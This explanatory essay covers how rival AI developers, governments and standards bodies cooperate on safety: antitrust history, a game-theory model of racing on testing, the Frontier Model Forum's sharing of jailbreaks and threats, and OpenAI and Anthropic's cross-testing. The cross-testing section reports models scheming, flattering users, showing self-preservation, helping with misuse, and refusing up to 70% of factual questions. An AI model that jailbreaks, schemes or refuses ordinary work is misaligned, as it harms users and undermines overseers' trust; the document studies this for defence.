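# How governments, international bodies and rival AI companies agree on safety practices

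## What pre-competitive cooperation on AI safety is, and why rivals need it

Pre-competitive cooperation is work that rival companies do together on matters they do not compete on, such as shared hazards, test methods and basic standards. In artificial intelligence, the rivals are mainly frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for many of the same customers, but they also share some information about how their models fail and how outsiders attack them. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with the other two, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

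Much of this work is a search for best practice, the method that a group of practitioners currently agrees is the most reliable for a task. Best practice is not binding unless a law or contract requires it, so much of its effect depends on who brings the practitioners together and what happens to their conclusions.

### From joint research to shared safety work

Pre-competitive cooperation is older than the AI industry and comes from joint industrial research. Slides for a 2010 workshop of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health, list three features shared by such collaborations. The participants face a common challenge that is critical for progress, no single organisation could feasibly meet it, and the solution would not be a profitable product by itself. The slides describe businesses as cooperating to make the pie larger while still competing over how to divide it. In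 AI, whether work counts as pre-competitive depends mostly on the profit condition. A reliable test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen earns almost nothing on its own, whereas a faster model earns a great deal.

US antitrust policy was hostile to joint research between industrial firms for much of the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Justice Department softened its position in 1980, and Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. The act let companies that notified the government of a joint research venture limit their exposure in an antitrust suit to the actual damage, instead of three times that amount. Congress extended the same protection to joint production in 1993, as the Department of Justice announced at the time, and later to organisations that develop standards.

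The best-known venture of the following years was SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Fourteen US chip makers formed it in 1987 and 1988, after Japanese producers had taken the lead in the industry. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, the Defense Department agreed to pay half of its $200 million annual budget, and the consortium turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States. The members were also wary of each other. In the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), SEMATECH's chairman emeritus, William Spencer, recalled an engineer whose employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." The engineers soon found that their companies had been working separately on the same problems.

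SEMATECH's success is less certain than its reputation suggests. American firms regained the lead by the mid-1990s, but Spencer himself also credited tariffs, exchange rates and changes in technology. Flamm and Wang counted only three studies of SEMATECH's effects with any claim to rigour. One of these, by the economists Irwin and Klenow, found a small and barely significant fall in members' research spending, which they took to mean that members had stopped duplicating each other's work. Flamm and Wang doubted that the data could support so definite a conclusion. Members kept paying after public funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which is perhaps better evidence of success. It shows that the venture was worth the money to them, but it doesn't settle the objection, recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*, that joint ventures dampen the competition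 on which innovation depends.

Flamm and Wang also distinguish between sharing information and coordinating, and the distinction applies to AI. Companies share information when they pool results to avoid repeating experiments, and they coordinate when they jointly decide how much each will spend. An AI developer that tells a rival how to test for a flaw is sharing information, while two developers that agree how long both will test before a release are coordinating. Most of the legal trouble starts with coordination.

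Cooperation among drug companies was closer to what AI developers are now attempting, because the companies pooled knowledge about harm. In the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, led by the non-profit Critical Path Institute, they shared information to develop better ways of detecting toxicity. In May 2008, US and European regulators accepted seven new urine tests for detecting kidney injury, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Companies could use the same tests while still competing on the drugs themselves.

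### Where the line runs

The line between pre-competitive and competitive work has never been fixed. The Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) reports that Aidan Power, a Pfizer executive, said his company would have considered the chemistry and quality of its products firmly competitive a few years earlier, but that even these were now open to discussion. Marcia Eisenberg of the laboratory company LabCorp thought diagnostic firms could easily share their quality systems and their standards for reporting adverse events. She also saw no problem in sharing much of the content of their operating procedures, but expected her legal and compliance colleagues to disagree.

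In AI, the clearest candidates for sharing are information about flaws and threats. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, on threats and on capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and technical signs of an attack as examples. Test methods are also candidates, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds incident reports, pooled computing power for safety work and common technical standards. It also describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models.

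Pre-competitive cooperation does not cover prices, release dates or model designs. The official compilation of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019), the amended form of the 1984 law, excludes from protection any exchange between competitors about costs, sales, profitability, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably require. Felstead thinks that if two labs agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, a court could treat this as price fixing even if the labs did it to fund further safety research. Customers benefit when rivals compete to release products sooner, much as they do when rivals compete on price. Model designs are the product itself, and a company that shared them might also be sharing whatever makes the model dangerous.

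Some work falls between the two, and its status is disputed. A technique that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model easier to sell. A rival may learn how to obtain a dangerous capability from a detailed warning about it. The sharpest dispute is over agreements to pause development or delay a release once a model fails a safety test, because any protection they give the public comes from restricting supply. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that a group of AI companies faced a lawsuit in September 2026 over an alleged agreement of this kind.

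### The collective action problem

Companies have reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these incentives are all weaker in AI than in older industries. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and even the developers may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Competition weakens the incentives further. If the first company to release gets the largest reward, a company gains an advantage by testing less, which gives its rivals a reason to test less too.

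This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it is better off not cooperating. In this argument, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. The companies can still compete as hard as they like on everything else.

A collective action problem does not by itself justify an agreement between rivals. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a price war also face one, and customers are better off when the companies fail to solve it. A race on safety is different because some of the harm falls on people outside the companies. Askell and colleagues also openly assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so the argument came from inside one of the racing companies.

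In a small example of the problem, developers A and B are about to release similar models, and each can test carefully or rush. The numbers are the value of the release to each company, with A's first.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests carefully, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. Whatever B does, A gets one more by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

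If the two companies share test methods and reports of flaws, a careful company's payoff could rise by an amount *c*. It might have fewer tests to invent, or it might close a hole before an attacker finds it. Careful testing is then worth 3 + *c* against a careful rival and 1 + *c* against a rival that rushes. Rushing is worth 4 and 2 in those cases, so testing is the better choice in both when *c* > 1. At *c* = 0.5, a careful company is better off than it was without sharing, but it would still do better by rushing (4 against 3.5, or 2 against 1.5). At *c* = 1.5, it does better by testing even if its rival rushes.

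Sharing can therefore reduce the burden of being careful, and a large enough reduction removes the dilemma. A smaller one helps companies that would have been careful anyway but doesn't change any company's choice.

The gain also has to go to careful companies in particular. If a company that rushes can also use the published fixes, and gains an amount *r* from them, being careful is the better choice only if *c* − *r* > 1. Publishing a safety method to everyone protects the most people but does the least to reward companies that test. The Institute of Medicine's slides list excluding free riders as one reason research consortia restrict access to their results.

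Trust makes no difference in the table above, because rushing gains a company exactly one extra unit whatever its rival does. Trust matters a great deal if sharing helps only when both companies do their part, for example because each writes half of the tests. Being careful while the rival rushes is then still worth 1, so if a company is sure its rival will rush, no value of *c* makes being careful worthwhile. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, A should test when *p* × *c* > 1. When *c* is 2, this means A must think B is more likely than not to test. A forum that lets companies see each other's safety work may raise *p* even when it adds little to *c*.

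Rivals also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each company tests carefully until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. The first to rush gains one extra unit now but loses one unit in each later round, so testing carefully is the better choice if a company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. With *c* at 0.5, the threshold falls to a quarter. Modest sharing can therefore sustain careful testing over a long relationship, even though it could not do so for a single release. But this works only if each company can tell when the other has rushed, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be clear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

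Sharing does not change the reward for rushing. If a customer, a court or a regulator takes an amount *f* from any company that rushes, care is the better choice when *c* + *f* > 1, so a *c* of 0.4 is enough if *f* is above 0.6. The history of self-regulation suggests, but does not prove, that such penalties help. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and spread good practice, and US chemical companies ran a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that INPO is generally thought to be the more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose real sanctions.

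The numbers in the table don't account for effects on the public, so two companies can both choose the careful option and still test less than the people exposed to their models would want.

### Who convenes, and how a practice hardens into law

Cooperation needs a convener to call meetings, set the agenda and decide who attends. There are three main kinds. Companies can convene themselves, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum. Governments and international bodies convene through summits and AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and develop test methods. Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, use committees and fixed procedures to reach consensus.

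Conveners decide separately who can contribute and who can see the results. The Institute of Medicine slides class the Human Genome Project as restricted in its contributors but open in its results, Linux as open in both, and a typical collaboration between companies as restricted in both. Restricting contributors makes sense when the work needs close coordination and quality control. Work on jailbreaks has a further reason to restrict results, because attackers can use a published method of attack. Collaborations are also slow to set up. Power said that two of the drug industry's consortia had taken at least 18 months to get started.

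In an invented example of how a safety practice spreads, staff from several developers meet privately to compare how they test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They find that one way of asking the questions misses most of the danger. The meeting's organiser publishes a guide that recommends the better method, and a standards organisation later rewrites the guide as requirements that an auditor can check. A government department or a large bank then puts the standard into its contracts, so a developer who ignores it loses the sale. Finally, a legislature or regulator requires the test of everyone. In the earlier example with two developers, the meeting and the guide can raise *c*, but only the contract or the law adds a dependable *f*.

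In drug safety, shared research has contributed to an official guideline. The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, a research consortium, studied which laboratory tests predict a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm in patients. An international expert group used the published results as supporting evidence for the guideline, S7B, and unexpected cases from approved drugs have since largely disappeared, according to *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*. The article's full title calls the institute a "global leader", so it may give the institute too much credit, but the link between the studies and the guideline is clear.

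A practice can also skip a stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a shorter route, in which the safety institutes of several countries agree on the best way to run a given evaluation and each country writes it into its own rules. This would produce a standard without a formal standards organisation. Sometimes the law comes first. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a European directive that required electronics makers to stop using lead solder. Manufacturers did not have to fear being undercut in Europe by rivals that kept using lead, because those rivals could not sell there.

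Voluntary sharing runs in several directions and covers near-misses and early signs, whereas a legal duty to report an incident runs one way, to an authority, after a defined event. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is credible because the early stages of turning voluntary practices into binding rules depend on candour that nobody can compel.

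### Four positions and three disputed questions

People who agree that rivals should cooperate on safety disagree about who should be in charge. Some want the companies to run the forums themselves, because they know the models best and can exchange sensitive findings quickly. Others want governments and international bodies to host the work, because they answer to a wider public and can turn the results into rules. A third group favours an industry-funded standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up such a body without government oversight, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Critics argue that the industry should not write its own standards. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

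Three disputed questions bear on the choice between these positions. The first is how far competition law allows rivals to agree on safety, and in particular on delay. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. The second is whether a closed membership skews the standards towards what suits the members. The third is whether agreed practices change what companies do or only describe what careful companies already did. In the example with two developers, this is the question of whether *c* is ever large enough to matter.

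## The case for forums run by the companies

The case for letting companies run their own safety forums begins with what their staff know. A developer has access to a new model before anyone else, and after release it holds the records of what customers and attackers do with it. Its staff are therefore often the first to see a hazard, and they know better than any outsider how they trained the model and which defences they have already tried. Supporters add that these people will describe a failure frankly only in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, the main company-run forum, argued in May 2026 that reporting duties, fear of lawsuits and fear of losing ground to competitors all discourage sharing.

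Another argument for these forums is speed, since a handful of companies can set up a working group without waiting for a law or a treaty. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint founding announcement, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the work urgent and the new forum "well-positioned to act quickly".

The claim that companies see hazards first is only partly true. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) argued that the hacking ability of that year's models should have surprised nobody. AI security researchers had used the trend on a software engineering test to predict a top score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models then scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos reached 93% soon afterwards. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used two leading models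 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Meserole wanted stronger channels from industry to policymakers, but his examples also show that outsiders can see a hazard coming. The companies' claim is strongest for unreleased models and for the messages attackers send to released ones, because outsiders cannot see either.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. They had just promised the Biden administration that they would let third parties test their systems before release, and CNN reported that US and European lawmakers were expected to push for binding rules that autumn. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and those six companies were still the only members in June 2026.

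The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it. The Forum's *Our mission* describes its governance as an executive director and an operating board of member representatives. This description doesn't mention the advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" that the founders had promised to set up within months.

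The Forum is small for the task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Most of the six board members listed in the report work on policy. Anthropic's representative, for example, is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. The case for the Forum depends on expertise that is mostly in the working groups below the board.

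To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, a test that few companies could pass for long. The current definition is looser and covers any model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can still join.

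A company must also have a record of safety work. As of September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The applicant had to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and that it supported outside evaluations. It also had to take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years. A company with no safety staff could not meet these conditions. But the terms require evidence when a company applies and mention no later check that a member still meets them. The Forum also claims no power to punish a member. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that three of the Forum's members now plan a separate body of that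 name.

The Frontier Model Forum does most of its work through four workstreams. Three cover biological risks, hacking with AI, and protecting the models from thieves and intruders. The fourth covers safety frameworks, the published rules in which a company states what it will test, what results count as dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. In August 2024 the Forum described how the groups operate. For example, biosafety specialists from the member companies form a standing group and hold workshops with researchers from universities, industry and government.

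The Forum also supports research outside its members through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founders and several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, for which the research group SecureBio wrote 322 questions to measure whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test.

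The test is a good result for the Forum, but it also limits the argument from expertise, because the member companies know their models but much of the knowledge of viruses is held by people outside them. The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Forum, which the model makers control, then took over the fund, whose money is meant partly for independent tests of their models.

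### How the information-sharing agreement works

Members of the Frontier Model Forum first shared information confidentially in a few trial runs. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers who used its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about the findings, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum then worked with the members' experts and lawyers for about a year on the scope and legal protections of a general agreement, which all the members had signed by March 2025.

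An invented case shows the steps. Security staff at company A find a way of phrasing requests that makes its model write working attack code, and they suspect that the same trick works on other companies' models. They first check that the finding belongs to one of the agreement's three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
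- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A company might describe who is behind an attack, how they got in, or the technical traces they left.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

Company A's trick is a vulnerability, so A may share it, but only with the other members. The Forum aims to reach the teams that build defences against the relevant risk, and it sees the narrow categories as a way to avoid overwhelming those teams with reports they can't use.

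The recipients may then use the information only for nine purposes listed by the Frontier Model Forum, all tied to safety and security. Company B could add A's trick to its own tests, train its model to refuse such requests, or build a detector that spots them. It could not use what it learned about A's model to write better code for its customers. This restriction protects A's commercial secrets. It also reduces antitrust risk, because rivals who share information only about defined hazards have less reason to discuss prices or release plans.

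It is hard to judge how well these safeguards work. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. Its announcement and later accounts don't specify a penalty for misuse or who would notice it. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests the lawyers' year of work did not settle the question.

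The agreement also makes sharing possible but not compulsory, so a member can apparently receive every report and contribute none. In the earlier example with two developers, sharing gave a careful company an extra gain *c*, and a company that rushed could get a gain *r* from the same material. Restricting the channel to members keeps *r* low for outsiders. But for a member that rushes its own testing, *r* may be almost as large as *c*, and then sharing does little to make careful testing the better choice. The public still benefits when the careless member fixes a hole, but the agreement is better suited to getting holes fixed than to discouraging companies from rushing.

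### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that, after nearly a year, members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come equally from a defender or an attacker, and to build sets of test questions on biological and cyber risks.

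The update contains no figures, such as how many reports the members exchanged, how many companies contributed, or how long anyone took to fix a flaw. It also describes no cases, not even old ones with the names removed. In May 2026 the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again gave no example. The claim may well be true, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to test its own model against it. But all the evidence comes from the Forum, which runs the exchange.

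The most specific account comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported, from people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The US companies believed that Chinese competitors were distilling their models in breach of their terms of service.

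Distillation is a useful example for supporters of company-run forums, because the evidence is in the companies' own traffic and a rival that has seen the same pattern can help identify it. There is also a safety reason to act. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies were also protecting their products from cheaper copies. Cooperation is easiest when safety and commercial interest align, so success against distillation is weak evidence that members would share a finding that embarrassed them or delayed a release.

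### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 paper distinguishes voluntary sharing from the legal duty to report an incident, and much of its case for confidentiality depends on that distinction. It also distinguishes both from incident response, which means containing the damage and recovering from it.

Company A's jailbreak could pass through all three. While only A's staff know of it, it is a warning sign that A can share with the other members through the Forum. If a criminal then uses it to break into a hospital's network, A moves to incident response, in which its engineers, lawyers and security staff block the method and trace the attacker, perhaps with outside help. If the law defines such a break-in as a reportable incident, A must also notify the authority within a set time. The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it "is not involved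 in mandatory incident reporting".

Each activity can fail when people design it for the purposes of another. The Forum warns that a short deadline may force a company to report before it knows the cause, and that a broad definition of an incident may bury serious reports under trivial ones. It also points out that an authority that receives reports may be unable to act on them. These warnings are sensible and apply as much to a regulator with no ties to industry as to one friendly to it.

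The distinction also suits the members, because near-misses and early signs of trouble are far more common than disasters, and reporting them stays voluntary under the Forum's scheme. The Forum wants companies that must report incidents to help define which ones count. They know which definitions would work in practice, but they would also gain from a narrow one.

### From private discussion to public document

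The Frontier Model Forum makes some of its members' discussions public. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications*. For example, the February 2026 technical report on hacking risks came from a discussion among rivals, and anyone can use it.

The process began in May 2024, when all the Forum's members signed public commitments at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Forum set up a workstream on what the frameworks had in common and brought together the people who led each company's work on cyber threats and tests. Its first papers were general and covered the parts of a framework and thresholds, which are the results at which a company must do more testing or add protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* then applied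 this guidance to hacking, drawing on "expert discussions among FMF member firms".

The report compares the companies' thresholds. Most of them address the danger that a model might enable people with little skill to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the danger that it might carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, as a major step.

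The comparison also shows disagreement. Amazon's threshold covers help given to a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the field. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Several companies ask whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The report acknowledges that nobody has agreed what these words mean, and that the frameworks generally say little about highly skilled attackers with large resources, who may be able to do the most harm.

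This candour about gaps has some value, and a regulator could start with the list of undefined words. But the companies had already published their frameworks, so a patient outsider could have compared them without attending a meeting. The private discussions added the judgement that a consensus exists and practical advice on testing and safeguards. Readers learn where the companies ended up, but not which of them argued for a stricter threshold or what evidence changed anyone's mind.

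Meserole cited the document to Congress four months later. In the same testimony, he pointed to a draft standard on frontier AI risks at INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards. The Forum says it contributes to this kind of standards work.

A later product is easier for outsiders to test. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today any scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score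 zero.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* then set out a rating method with four very similar measures. Executives of five members praised the method in the announcement, which has no statement from Meta. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. An independent researcher could run the same test, and a poor result would be hard to dismiss.

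### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two companies can also cooperate without a forum. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

The access was modest. OpenAI (2025) used the public interface available to any paying developer, and each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the tests. OpenAI compared the Claude models with its own and usually let the Claude models reason, or work through a problem in writing before answering.

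| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a hidden password secret | Both scored a perfect 1.000 | o3 also scored 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini were stronger |
| Answering factual questions without inventing facts | Refused up to 70% of questions; accuracy was low on the rest | o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
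| Avoiding scheming, or deceptive pursuit of a hidden goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without | o3 was among the best; o4-mini was weak |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattery of users, self-preservation and help with misuse. It found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of either company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

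These results don't support a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI's staff had written some of the hardest prompts by attacking particular models, and then reused them on Claude, so a model might do well simply because it had different weaknesses. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one set of jailbreak tests the Claude models matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for those mistakes. Both companies built the tests to be difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often the models fail with ordinary users. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

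The exercise also came too late to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, because the companies tested models that were already on sale. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, though they could still inform later models.

Anthropic and OpenAI's evaluation of each other's models still supports the argument from expertise. Each company brought tests that the other had not designed, and OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations outside OpenAI's own priorities. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic hoped the exercise would help establish best practices. OpenAI thought that shared testing tools would make the exercise easier to repeat, and it named the US and British AI safety institutes as well placed to help with this.

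However, the exercise weakens the argument from confidentiality, because two direct rivals published unflattering findings about each other by name, along with examples of the attacks. Companies can evidently be frank in public about the behaviour of released models, at least when the findings are not dangerous in themselves and neither company looks much worse than the other. They have more reason to keep secret a new jailbreak that still works, or a method that would help someone make a weapon.

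### What outsiders can check

The obvious objection to the Forum's private channel is that outsiders can't tell whether it works. From the public record, the members might be exchanging urgent warnings every week, or they might be exchanging little that matters and still presenting the agreement to legislators as proof that they cooperate. Outsiders also have to trust the companies not to discuss forbidden subjects such as release dates.

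Meserole's testimony comes closest to a reply. He said the Forum publishes what it can about capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website, and keeps a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. He also argued that such channels should aim for useful signals rather than volume. An earlier Forum paper, from March 2025, similarly proposed three tiers for the results of biological tests, with some open to the public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept within the company.

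This is a good reason to keep the contents secret, but a weaker reason to publish no figures at all. Publishing the number of members that contributed in a year, or the typical time from a warning to a fix, would give an attacker almost no help. Meserole is right that a raw count of reports could mislead, because a channel full of trivial reports would look busy, but the time to a fix doesn't have that problem.

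In their 2023 announcement, the founders also promised trusted channels between "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". Nearly three years later, the agreement still covered only the members. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers first and was exploring how to include governments. Many developers already brief the US government separately through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US AI safety institute. Officials may therefore know more than the public, but what they learn depends on what each company chooses to tell them.

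An outside body could inspect the Forum's records in confidence and publish only a judgement on whether the exchange works. A government agency could do this, but Meserole told Congress that companies need to know when an agency might have to disclose information they volunteer. Until they know, they have a reason to keep their frankest exchanges among themselves.

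## The case for governments and international bodies as hosts

The members of the Frontier Model Forum can't independently vouch for their own exchange, but a public body with no model to sell could inspect it. A public host can also admit companies and countries that an industry group would leave out, keep secrets under laws that the companies don't control, and answer to voters for the result.

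Governments have brought in companies from outside the Forum, whose six members are all American. When the British and South Korean governments held a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and ten of them were not Forum members. The ten included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Jailbreaks that work on American models may well work on these companies' models too.

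AI companies have sometimes asked governments to host meetings. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the companies' request, the administration then held another meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

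Governments are useful hosts partly because they know things companies don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists assets of the US government that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI was arguing for a federal framework at the time, so it had an interest in praising the government, but the claim is hard to dispute. In the earlier example, company A's staff can work out how their jailbreak operates and the other developers can say whether it affects their models, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know that a hostile state is already using it.

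Public bodies can also test companies' claims. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Rivals can find such flaws too, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's models, but they have competing products to promote.

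Governments are accountable to voters, but only to a limited extent. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures. Voters can eventually remove those officials, but not the Forum's board. However, people in Kenya or Brazil who use American models cannot vote in US elections, and international bodies represent them only through their governments.

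### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments remain the most demanding pledge to come out of the AI summits. A company that signs agrees to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The company promises not to develop or release a model if no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds.

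Suppose company A's threshold is reached when a model gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. Its tests show that a new model does this, so A trains the model to refuse and adds a filter. A can release the model if the tests then show that novices no longer get much help, but it has promised to hold the model back if a simple jailbreak still defeats both safeguards.

The signatories had to set all this out in the safety frameworks due before the Paris summit. They could leave out details if publishing them would increase the danger, or would reveal commercial secrets for too little public benefit, but they were supposed to share more with trusted bodies, such as their home governments.

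The weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds. It may consult its government, but no government has to approve them. One company can set a strict threshold and another a loose one, and both will have kept the pledge.

The hosts' main contribution was a public deadline. In February 2025, anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, whereas outsiders can check less about what the Forum's members share privately. Governments set the task, and the Forum's workstream on safety frameworks then helped its members carry it out. In the example with two developers, a published framework gives A some evidence about B's intentions and may raise *p*, A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. It doesn't reliably raise *f*, what a developer loses by rushing, unless a regulator, a court or a customer holds B to the framework.

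### From Paris to New Delhi

Later summits asked less of companies on severe risks. The Paris summit, which France hosted with India, produced a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The frameworks companies had promised in Seoul were due that week, but were no longer the meeting's main business.

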